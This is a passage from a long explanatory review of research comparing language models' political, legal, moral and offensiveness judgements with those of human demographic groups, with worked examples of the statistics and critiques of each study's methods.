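As a further check, Wightman and colleagues drew new samples from each model's 20 answers and from the respondents 5,000 times, recalculating everything each time. The models' overall scores varied considerably, with DeepSeek V4's, for example, ranging from 0.59 to 0.65. But the differences between groups were stable, so the ranking of groups is more reliable than any single score, as it was in the US poll study. Because the check could drop more questions but not restore the eight already dropped, it doesn't show how those eight would have changed the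 results.

It doesn't test other wordings either, since all 20 attempts used the same prompt, and wording can matter a great deal. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for, some argued against and some were neutral. The study measured where each model's neutral passages lay between its arguments for and against. Differences between prompts within the same model, language and topic made up 88% of the variation in that position.

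Language accounted for 62% of the remaining, systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%. The European respondents answered in their own languages, but the models answered only in English. A Bulgarian who uses a chatbot in Bulgarian may therefore get different answers from those in the study.

Those answers might also be closer to the views of Bulgarians. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on the World Values Survey, a similar survey that covers a wider range of countries. Prompts in the language of a country's questionnaire brought the models closer to that country's answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. German prompts raised average agreement with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861, although GPT-5's agreement fell very slightly. Chinese prompts raised average agreement with China from 0.812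 to 0.837. However, Amayuelas and colleagues found that shifts between languages matched known cultural differences no better than chance.

A gain of about 0.02 is much smaller than the gap of 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, and Sweden's score would probably also rise if the prompts were in Swedish. English prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between countries, though they could change the order of countries with similar scores. The effect of English prompts on the gaps between rich and poor or religious and secular people within a country is unknown. For example, a prompt in Polish might bring a model closer to the average Pole but move it further from some Poles.

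## Legal reasonableness: 26 models and 500 survey participants

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared the answers of 26 models with those of 500 people. The questions asked for quantities, such as how many hours a parent can reasonably leave a 12-year-old at home alone, or how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The European survey used numbered options instead, and people may use such scales differently. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of participants who were White, male, more educated or older. The age result conflicts with several earlier studies, but the evidence for it is weak.

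### Why the law asks what is reasonable

Many laws depend on whether someone behaved reasonably. In the United States, a shop that fails to take reasonable care must compensate a customer who slips on a spill. The police may not carry out unreasonable searches, and an offer without a deadline lapses if nobody accepts it within a reasonable time.

Legal theorists call such a test a standard, as opposed to a rule. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, as would be a law giving shops three minutes to clean up a spill. Reasonable care is a standard, so someone has to judge whether ten minutes was too long in the circumstances. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that rules give people clearer guidance than standards do, but shut out considerations that a just decision might need.

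Jurors with no legal training often make this judgement, but Jaeger notes in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021) that very little research has examined how. Under one economic theory, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Tobia concludes in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026) that ordinary people don't seem to reason this way. For *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Tobia asked more than 200 people about 13 quantities, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. The amounts people called reasonable tended to fall between those they thought average and those they thought ideal.

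Two groups could therefore understand "reasonable" the same way and still give different numbers, because they have different experience of what is usual or different ideals. Legal scholars have suggested that men and women may disagree about when a mistake about sexual consent is reasonable, and that Black and White people may disagree about when a police stop is reasonable.

*Whose Eyes are You Going to Believe?* found such disagreement, though along cultural and ideological lines. It showed 1,350 Americans a video of a chase in which a police officer rammed a fleeing driver's car. The Supreme Court had ruled for the officer, reasoning that no reasonable juror could deny that the driver was a deadly risk to the public. Most viewers agreed with the Court, but some groups were much less likely to.

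### Up to 520 model answers per question

Patel and colleagues took Tobia's 13 questions and added 12 of their own, on subjects such as policing, immigration, employment and family life. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys. About half gave the reasonable amount for each question, and the others gave the ideal amount so that the researchers could see whether models leaned towards the ideal.

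The models, from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, date from 2024 and 2025, so none is among the strongest today. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and told it to give only a number and no reasoning. They removed extreme answers from both people and models.

The table shows six of the questions on which models and people clearly differed. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen person's, counting ties as half.

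| Question | People's median | Models' median | Model answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 66% |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 79% |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 17% |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 29% |
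| Ban on working for a competitor (months) | 6 | 12 | 78% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgements fairly well, and that on no question is the models' typical answer wildly different from people's. This is hard to reconcile with the question on immigrant detention, where the models' median is nine times as high as people's, but it fairly describes most questions. The distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, though most of the differences were moderate. On the other two, about construction delays and how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them, they found no significant difference of any kind.

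### Narrower answers and a possible tilt

The models' answers were often much more uniform than people's. At least half of the models' answers on traffic stops were exactly 15 minutes, whereas the typical person's answer was 3 minutes away from the human median. The models almost always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule.

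The typical distance from the median was reported for 22 questions. It was smaller for the models than for people on 13 of them, equal on four and larger on five. On immigrant detention, it was 60 days for the models and 8 days for people.

On the questions in the table, the models' answers were also more favourable to the government or to companies than people's were. Patel and colleagues found the same for how long police may track a suspect by GPS without a warrant. They acknowledge that they didn't design the questions to test for such a lean, and some answers lean the other way. The models tended to give lower figures than people for the price of a city's demonstration permit, unexpected costs in a building contract, and the number of data breaches a technology company has each year.

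Some of the apparent tilt may come from actual law in the models' training text. Patel and colleagues argue that the answers are unlikely to be in that text, but the law gives a number for some questions. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and federal law gives the government 90 days to remove an immigrant after a final removal order. A model that answers 90 days may be repeating a statute that most participants had never heard of. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the models' answers on detention were far from 90 days.

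### Cosine similarity

To compare groups across all 25 questions, the researchers first rescaled the answers to each question to run from 0 to 1. Otherwise, questions about thousands of dollars would outweigh those about a few weeks. Each group and each family of models then had a list of 25 numbers, one per question. Cosine similarity measures how far two such lists, $g$ and $m$, have the same proportions:

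$$\cos(g,m) = \frac{\sum_i g_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the proportions are identical. The lowest possible value is 0, because no rescaled answer is negative. The formula is the same as for the Pearson correlation, except that it doesn't subtract the averages first.

Suppose a model's rescaled answers to three questions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. One group answers 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Each answer is twice the model's, but the group's cosine similarity with the model is 1. Another group answers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which matches the model exactly on the first two questions, but its similarity is only 0.95.

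The score can therefore miss a general difference in how much two groups permit. This is a drawback for legal questions, because a tenant or a judge needs an actual number of hours or days. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which also compares models with people on legal judgements, points out that policymakers would probably rely on the absolute level of a model's answers.

### Which participants the models came closest to

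Patel and colleagues split the participants into two groups by each trait and calculated each group's average answers. The answers of all six model families were closer to those of men, White people, people with at least a bachelor's degree and people aged 45 or over than to those of the other group in each pair. This was true whether the averages were means or medians.

They then ran a Monte Carlo test. To simulate a person aged 45 or over, they drew an answer to each of the 25 questions at random from that age group, so each answer could come from a different person. They drew a list of model answers in the same way, calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, and repeated the process thousands of times.

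| Groups compared | Closer group | Other group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.7020 | 0.6945 | 0.10 |
| White and non-White | 0.7020 | 0.6856 | 0.22 |
| Aged 45 or over and 18–44 | 0.7056 | 0.6909 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or more and less education | 0.7056 | 0.6874 | 0.25 |

These differences are small. A difference of 0.20 standard deviations means that a simulated older person is closer to the models than a simulated younger one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

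All four differences are highly significant in the paper's statistical tests, but those tests treat the simulated pairs as data from separate people. The published figures imply about 10,000 pairs per group, whereas only about 110 of the participants who gave reasonable amounts were 45 or over. The same age gap would not be significant with 100 pairs per group but would look overwhelming with a million. The tests therefore can't show whether another 500 people would produce the same gap. To test that, the researchers would have to resample whole participants or shuffle the age labels among them.

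The simulation also gives lower scores to groups whose members disagree more, as the Wasserstein score can. Comparing group averages largely avoids this problem and gave the same ranking. But as with the 100 annotators, agreement among models adds little evidence, because all the models are compared with the same group of people.

Some of the age gap could also be due to ethnicity if the older participants were more often White, as older Americans are. Only about 64 of the participants who gave reasonable amounts were non-White, including about 24 Black and 22 Asian participants, so the result is weak evidence about any one ethnic group.

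Across 25 questions and four traits, groups of people differed significantly in only three cases. More educated participants gave higher figures for the hourly fee of a charity's lawyer, and men gave higher figures for loan interest rates and the price of a demonstration permit. All six model families were significantly closer to the more educated group on lawyers' fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates. On permit prices, the models were not reliably closer to either sex. The match on fees may come more from knowledge of what lawyers charge than from a shared view of what is fair.

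No single question showed a significant age difference. Patel and colleagues say that small differences in the same direction could add up over 25 questions. That is possible, and with about 250 people and a strict threshold, their test could easily miss small differences. But the combined score is still the only evidence for the age result.

### Why older participants here and younger ones elsewhere?

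Most of the models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested came closest to annotators under 30. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, with World Values Survey answers and also found a general lean towards younger people. Chance could explain some of the conflict, since the age results from both the 100 annotators and the Prolific participants are fragile.

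The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define "older" differently. In the reasonableness study, more than four fifths of the older participants were between 45 and 64, and only about 18 were 65 or over. Just over half of the "younger" group were between 35 and 44, and only about seven people were under 25. Models' judgements could therefore be far from those of people 65 or over and still be closer to the 45-and-over group's than to the younger group's. Results for narrower age bands would show whether this is the case.

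Another plausible reason is the subject of the questions. Many of the 25 concern contracts, loans, lawyers and building work, which people over 45 have usually had more experience with. If models have learned the customary figures from text, they could match older people here and younger people on sexual ethics. Other studies show that the age pattern can change with the subject. *The Generation Gap* found exceptions to the lean towards the young, including happiness and well-being. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. The age pattern varied between the three tasks, although the models and the score were the same. But each task had different annotators, so the subject may not be the only cause.

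The two scores could also give different results. Galarnyk and colleagues' ADA-Met score tends to count against small groups, such as their 11 annotators over 50, whereas cosine similarity ignores a general difference in level. Neither team applied the other's score to its own data, so the effect of the choice of score is unknown. Because the two studies also differ in questions and participants, comparing their results can't separate the effects of these three factors.

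Newer models are unlikely to be the whole reason the two studies differ on age, particularly for Llama. Both studies tested GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. In the earlier study, all three models were closest to people under 40. In the later one, the OpenAI and Llama families were both closer to people aged 45 or over, although two of the five Llama models were the shared ones. The European comparison also found no common age pattern among models from 2025 and 2026. But Patel and colleagues report their age results only by family, so the newer models in each family could have outweighed the shared ones. Separate scores for the three shared models would settle this without any new data.

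## Real moral dilemmas on which people disagree

A model can give the most common answer in every age group without showing that many people in each group disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas. The verdicts were close when nearly everyone agreed, but not when people were divided. The study shows that models leave out answers that few people give, but it doesn't show whether they leave out minority groups, because it never compares agreement between groups.

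### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

The dilemmas come from r/amitheasshole, the Reddit forum that also supplied situations for Social Chemistry 101. One poster asks whether it was wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and the replies in which readers judged whether the poster was in the wrong and explained why.

Models tend to side with whoever tells the story, and they may have been trained on much of the forum. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post without the forum's typical framing. They asked it three times whether the retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings for which it answered no every time.

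The retelling removed most of the bias towards the poster. The models' verdicts diverged from the readers' by 0.12 (0 means identical distributions) on original posts where over 90% of readers sided with the poster, and by more than 0.35 where over 90% sided against the poster. On the retold versions, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

The final dataset has 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas are spread evenly over five levels of consensus, from 50–60% of readers giving the majority verdict to 90–100%.

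People and models did slightly different tasks. Readers of the original post judged whether the poster was in the wrong, often after seeing other replies. The models judged whether the behaviour in the retold version was morally acceptable.

### Comparing repeated answers with many people's verdicts

If 32 people had judged a dilemma, the researchers also asked the model 32 times. They used a setting at which a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. With $h_i$ as the share of people who find the behaviour in dilemma $i$ acceptable and $m_i$ as the share of the model's answers that do, the gap is

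$$\Delta_i = |h_i - m_i|$$

Suppose 20 of the 32 people answer "acceptable" and the model gives that answer every time. The shares are 0.625 and 1, so the gap is 0.375.

The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025. The average gap was 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models, 0.29 to 0.33 for the three Claude models and 0.31 to 0.34 for the other four. Mixing answers from all the models reduced the gap to 0.22.

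These averages reveal little on their own, because two very different imaginary models would both score 0.25:

| Share of people giving the majority verdict | Gap if a model always gives the majority verdict | Gap if a model gives each verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
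| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The real models came close to people's verdicts when at least 90% of people agreed, but the gap grew as consensus fell. On the most divided fifth of dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the mixture. The model that always gives the majority verdict shows a similar pattern, but any model that never varied its verdict would have a gap of at least 0.40 on every dilemma in that fifth. The OpenAI models must therefore have given mixed answers to some of them, though Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one verdict.

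That verdict isn't always the majority's. In the first version of the study, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) report that the verdict was usually "acceptable". If 55% of people find some behaviour unacceptable and a model always accepts it, the model's answers leave out the majority's opinion.

One could object that a person who judged the same dilemma 32 times would also repeat themselves. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), who use a similar method in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, answer that people do use models this way, putting the same kind of question to a single system again and again. If 32 people ask the same chatbot about a divisive question, they may hear only one side, whereas they would hear both if each asked a different friend.

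### Estimating disagreement

As with Pew's questions on economic inequality, a model whose answers are far from people's may still estimate people's answers well. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). When they asked GPT-5 for its own rating 500 times per scenario, 54% of its answers would have had to change to match the distribution of people's ratings. When they asked it to estimate what share of people would choose each rating, 27% of the estimated answers would have had to change.

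The first of those prompts didn't mention other people, so some of the improvement could come from asking a different question. But the researchers found a similar difference when they told GPT-4.1 to answer as a randomly selected participant in an international survey on family values. Its repeated answers were 52% away from the pooled responses from 32 countries, while its direct estimates were 13% away.

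Russo and colleagues' results therefore concern models' verdicts and don't show that models lack information about the other side. That information helps a user only if the chatbot offers it or the user thinks to ask.

### A narrower range of reasons

The models also gave a reason for each verdict. To compare these reasons with people's, Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values in each one, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as honesty, loyalty and privacy. Five human annotators checked and revised the groups.

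People and models shared nine of their ten most common values. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's. Autonomy was the most common value for both, at 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People brought up inclusivity, convenience and communication more often than models did.

To widen the range, the researchers developed a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives the model a different set of priorities each time it judges a dilemma. It has four steps:

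1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across the whole dataset. Call these shares $G_0$.
2. For each topic $t$, fit a separate set of shares, $G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$. A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. The higher $\alpha$ is, the closer the topic's shares stay to $G_0$.
3. For each answer needed, randomly draw a profile of a few values from the topic's shares, such as honesty 0.5, family 0.3 and freedom 0.2.
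4. Instruct the model to judge the dilemma according to that profile.

The profiles don't contain the human verdicts. The method probably works because people's values support different verdicts on a divisive dilemma. For example, a profile dominated by honesty may lead to condemning a kind lie, while one dominated by compassion may lead to excusing it. If someone steals for fun, almost any profile leads to the same verdict.

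The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the mixture of models to 8 with the profiles. The method did more than make answers random, because random answers would have produced large gaps on the dilemmas where people agreed. The top ten values also made up a smaller share of the models' mentions, down from 81.6% to 51.3%.

The gain is probably smaller on new dilemmas. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, which gave the best result of the five settings they tried on the same dilemmas. With $\alpha = 1$ the gap was 18 points, and with $\alpha = 50$ it was 14. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the method reduced the gap from 24 points to 11, which is a fairer estimate of its benefit.

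The reported improvement on the most divided dilemmas, from 31 points to 5, is surprisingly large. Even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the shares of people choosing each answer would miss by about 7 points on average, by chance, if it answered each dilemma 32 times. A gap of 5 points is plausible only if the researchers pooled several runs.

Because a user normally sees one answer rather than 32, Russo and colleagues also tested a version that combines several profiles into a single explanation. A hundred participants each compared five of these with ordinary explanations. They rated the combined explanations as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The researchers report this preference as statistically significant, but a split that close in 500 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

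### Minority opinions and minority groups

The gap between a model and everyone who judged a dilemma can't show whose opinions are missing. Suppose 80 younger and 20 older people judge a dilemma. Seventy find the behaviour acceptable, 30 don't, and the model always answers "acceptable". The gap is 0.30 however the 30 dissenters are divided between the age groups:

| | Dissent spread evenly | Dissent concentrated among older people |
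|---|---|---|
| Younger dissenters (of 80) | 24 | 16 |
| Older dissenters (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| Younger people who agree with the model | 70% | 80% |
| Older people who agree with the model | 70% | 30% |

The model leaves out a minority opinion in both cases, but it agrees much less with older people only in the second. Even that case proves little, because it is a single dilemma and older people might be in the majority on the next one.

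Russo and colleagues have no data on the commenters' income or education. Some commenters mention their age or gender, and the researchers estimated both for the others from the Reddit forums where they post. But the researchers used this information only to write prompts telling models to answer as someone of that age or gender, and did not report agreement by group.

Researchers would need to know the age, income and education of the people judging these dilemmas to check whether members of one group are in the minority more often than others, and whether the model's verdict goes against that group more often. They would also need far more people per dilemma, because with 32 verdicts many groups would have only two or three members.

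The existing age estimates would allow a rough first test without new data, but they can't show whose views are missing from the forum. If few people over 65 post there, a model could match the forum's verdicts perfectly and still be far from older people's views.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model and a person may give the same verdict but different reasons for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* with 500 short cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions for testing models. Three people and seven models judged each case, and for three of the five types of question they also chose their reasons from a list.

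Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88–89% of cases, but often for different reasons. In one case, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. This was typical of the questions about excuses, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%) and these three models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

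The difference matters for new cases because someone who thinks the theft is irrelevant would also reject a harmless but irrelevant excuse, while a model that objects only to the theft might accept it. But Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

People also disagreed about the grounds for their judgements. For everyday wrongdoing, annotators could select several principles, such as harm, honesty or respect. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both parties selected divided by the number at least one of them selected. It averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so much of the difference between people and models also exists among people. Overlap among the three leading models was higher, at 0.69. All the human judgements came from only five annotators with a broadly Central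 European background, so a larger and more varied group might differ even more.

### Moral foundations and more capable models

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) examines which moral concerns models weigh more heavily than the public does. Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In US research, liberals emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

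Kirgis had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 brief scenes, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In most scenes, the behaviour violates one moral foundation, such as loyalty when an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with average ratings from a 2015 survey, describing the survey as nationally representative of Americans.

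On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty. This fits the liberal lean in the US poll study. But Kirgis compared the models only with the average American, so the result doesn't show how close the models' judgements are to those of liberals or conservatives.

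Kirgis also reports that larger and more capable models from nearly every developer are further from public opinion, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from the models' positions on a two-dimensional chart that summarises their ratings. Kirgis does not estimate how much the distance grows or test whether chance could explain it, and calls the results preliminary. More capable models are also usually newer, so changes in how developers train them could be responsible. The human ratings were about ten years old, and public opinion may have changed since.

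### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models express indecision when a choice is hard, and presented the study at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026. They gave nine models pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney. In the main test, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependants. The human choices came from earlier experiments with members of the public. The study doesn't compare the choices of different demographic groups.

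Across 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. Each model answered all 14 pairs 60 times, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of its choices went against the human or model majority for that pair.

In a separate set of patient pairs, the models' uniform answers did not always match the choice of most people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, the models chose the same patient as over 90% of people. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient that most people did not. For example, they gave more weight than people did to a patient's serious crimes and were less willing to let child dependants outweigh those crimes.

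The researchers then let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Someone who chooses a coin flip may have a clear preference but not want to decide who lives. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University article, quotes Hosseini as suggesting that people choose the coin flip "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". The models' rare use of the coin is therefore good evidence that they commit to an answer more readily than people do, but weaker evidence that they are overconfident.

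Training can make models flip the coin more often, but not reliably on the decisions where people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten further decisions per person. The models never chose the coin before training and chose it often afterwards. Over 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped.

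Some of these errors were unavoidable, because two people can respond differently to the same pair of patients, and the models were given only the patients' descriptions, with no information about who was deciding. The best of the four models predicted 65.8% of the decisions correctly, and a simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 64.4%, which suggests that the limit on accuracy comes largely from the data.

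## Offensive language: how much of the gap is due to demographics

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) treat calling a comment offensive as a moral judgement, because it means judging that the comment breaks a norm about how people should speak to or about each other. This kind of judgement also has the best data for checking whether a demographic gap repeats across datasets, because several large datasets include individual ratings along with each annotator's gender and ethnicity.

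In the most thorough check, the only gap that appears in every dataset is that models match White annotators better than Black annotators. This gap is much less consistent when the researchers combine the ratings differently, and some of it probably comes from the small number of Black annotators per text.

### Conflicting results from the same ratings

Early studies disagreed about which groups' ratings models match most closely. *Aligning with Whom?* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) had four models rate 1,500 Reddit comments from POPQUORN, a dataset with ratings from a representative sample of US adults. It concluded that the models' ratings were closest to those of White people and women. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude on the same comments. Both models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators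 than Black annotators, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but no closer to women's than to men's. Santy and colleagues, using their volunteers' ratings of hate speech, found that GPT-4 agreed more with Asian Americans than with White Americans.

Much of the conflict over gender disappears in the later version of the first study. The 2023 version compared the models' correlations with men's and women's average ratings but did not test whether the small differences could be due to chance. The later version, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025), ran that test on nine models. For offensiveness, only one model's ratings were significantly closer to women's. Five models' ratings were closer to women's on a different task, rating the politeness of emails. Men and women in POPQUORN hardly differ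 in what they find offensive, so a model's ratings could hardly be much closer to one group's than to the other's.

The 2025 version also reports that all nine models were closer to White annotators. In its own figures for offensiveness, however, six models were significantly further from Black annotators, two showed no significant difference, and one was slightly closer to them.

### Five datasets, two ways of combining ratings

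Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on five datasets with about 220,000 ratings in total. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar, a small open model. The datasets include POPQUORN and the hate-speech ratings by Santy and colleagues' volunteers.

The researchers combined each group's ratings of a text into one rating, using either the rounded average or the most common rating, and correlated these combined ratings with the model's. If three people rate a comment 1, 1 and 5, the average rounds to 2, but the most common rating is 1. The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o mini.

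| Dataset | Ratings | White, average | Black, average | White, most common | Black, most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Volunteers' hate-speech ratings | 4,417 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| POPQUORN | 12,088 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

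When annotators' ratings were averaged, all three models agreed less with Black annotators than with White ones in all five datasets, and no gap's margin of error included zero. When the most common rating was used instead, the gap was clearly different from zero for all three models only in POPQUORN and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In Annotators with Attitudes, Gemini had a slightly higher correlation with Black annotators (0.85) than with White ones (0.84).

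No other difference was as consistent. With averaged ratings, GPT-4o mini was closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth, and the gap was never more than 0.04. On the volunteers' ratings, its correlation was 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.66 with White annotators. With the most common rating instead of the average, it was 0.70 with Asian annotators and 0.69 with White annotators. The gap was much larger in POPQUORN, where its correlation was 0.48 with Asian annotators and 0.67 with White annotators.

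### Fewer raters, lower correlations

In POPQUORN, switching from the average rating to the most common one lowers the correlation with White annotators by 0.11 but barely changes the correlation with Black annotators. The number of raters would explain this. A typical comment has about six ratings from White annotators, while comments rated by any Black annotators have only one or two ratings from them. Averaging six ratings removes a lot of individual noise, and using only the most common rating brings some of it back. With one or two ratings, the two methods give nearly the same result.

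The formula used above for the volunteers' moral ratings can roughly estimate the effect of having fewer raters. GPT-4o mini's correlation with all annotators together, about eight per comment, is 0.67. Its correlation is 0.58 with men alone and 0.61 with women alone, with about four raters per comment in each case. If halving the number of raters is the only reason for this drop, the agreement between individual annotators is about 0.25. The model's correlation with a group that has one or two raters per comment should then be about 0.47, even if the group judges exactly as everyone else does. The actual correlation with Black annotators is 0.42. On this estimate, the number of raters accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.25 gap between White and Black annotators.

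The rest of the gap may be real. Schäfer and colleagues compared the models with individual ratings instead of group averages, so the number of raters per comment couldn't have caused the gap they found. The number of raters also doesn't explain the gap in the Social Bias Inference Corpus well. Hispanic annotators, like Black annotators, are a small share of that dataset, yet GPT-4o mini's correlation with them is 0.61, slightly higher than with White annotators. But only 280 people rated the whole corpus, and few of them were Black. Alipour and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling ratings, not people, so we can't tell from these margins whether other Black annotators would have produced the same gap.

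### Three rival explanations

Alipour and colleagues then asked whether something other than demographics could explain the gaps. They used a regression to predict whether a model would choose exactly the same option as an individual annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. They added three factors:

- **Difficulty of the text.** One group may happen to receive more texts on which people disagree. If $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose option $k$ out of $N$ options, difficulty is $-\sum_k p_k \ln(N p_k)$. It is highest, at 0, when the ratings are evenly spread. With three options it is lowest, at about −1.1, when everyone agrees.
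- **Sensitivity.** Some annotators see offence more readily than others. The researchers ranked everyone who rated a text by how offensive they found it.
- **Agreement within the group.** A model can't match a divided group well. If an annotator gives the rating $x$ and their group's average for the text is $\bar{x}_g$, agreement is $-|x-\bar{x}_g|$. The researchers calculated it separately for gender and ethnicity.

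GPT-4o mini matched annotators less often on difficult texts, and more often if they were sensitive or agreed with their group.

Agreement can be inflated when groups are small. If only one Black annotator rates a text, the group's average is that person's own rating, so agreement is automatically perfect. The paper doesn't mention excluding the annotator's own rating from the average.

### What the regression explains

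With only gender, ethnicity and the dataset as predictors, the regression for GPT-4o mini had a pseudo-R-squared of 0.015. Adding the other factors raised it to 0.213. Pseudo-R-squared measures how much better a regression predicts yes-or-no outcomes than a baseline that gives every case the same probability. The usual version is

$$1 - \frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

where $L$ is the probability that the regression gives to all the actual outcomes together, and $L_0$ is the probability that the baseline gives to them. A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means perfect prediction.

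The baseline gives every rating a 60% chance of a match. For a typical rating (using the geometric mean), it assigns a probability of about 51% to the actual outcome, whether match or non-match. With a pseudo-R-squared of 0.015, this probability is 51.5%, and with 0.213 it is 59%. Knowing an annotator's gender and ethnicity therefore hardly helps to predict whether the model will match a particular rating.

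Comparing 0.015 with 0.213 is not an exact comparison of demographics with the three factors, because each figure includes something else. The first includes differences between datasets, so gender and ethnicity explain even less than 0.015. The second includes the annotator's own rating, which had the largest effect of all the added predictors. That rating is also part of the outcome being predicted, which is whether the model gave the same rating as the annotator.

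The pseudo-R-squared can also be low when the gap between groups is sizeable. Suppose a model matches 65% of the ratings from one group and 55% of those from another group of the same size. Many people would call that ten-percentage-point gap important, but the pseudo-R-squared would be only 0.008 because most of the variation is within the groups.

The three factors help predict which ratings a model matches, but for two of the three models they don't explain the White–Black gap. For GPT-4o mini, the odds of a match (the chance of a match divided by the chance of no match) were 7% lower for Black annotators than for White ones before the factors were added, and 11% lower after. For Solar, the difference grew from 7% to 16%. For Gemini, it shrank from 3% to 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

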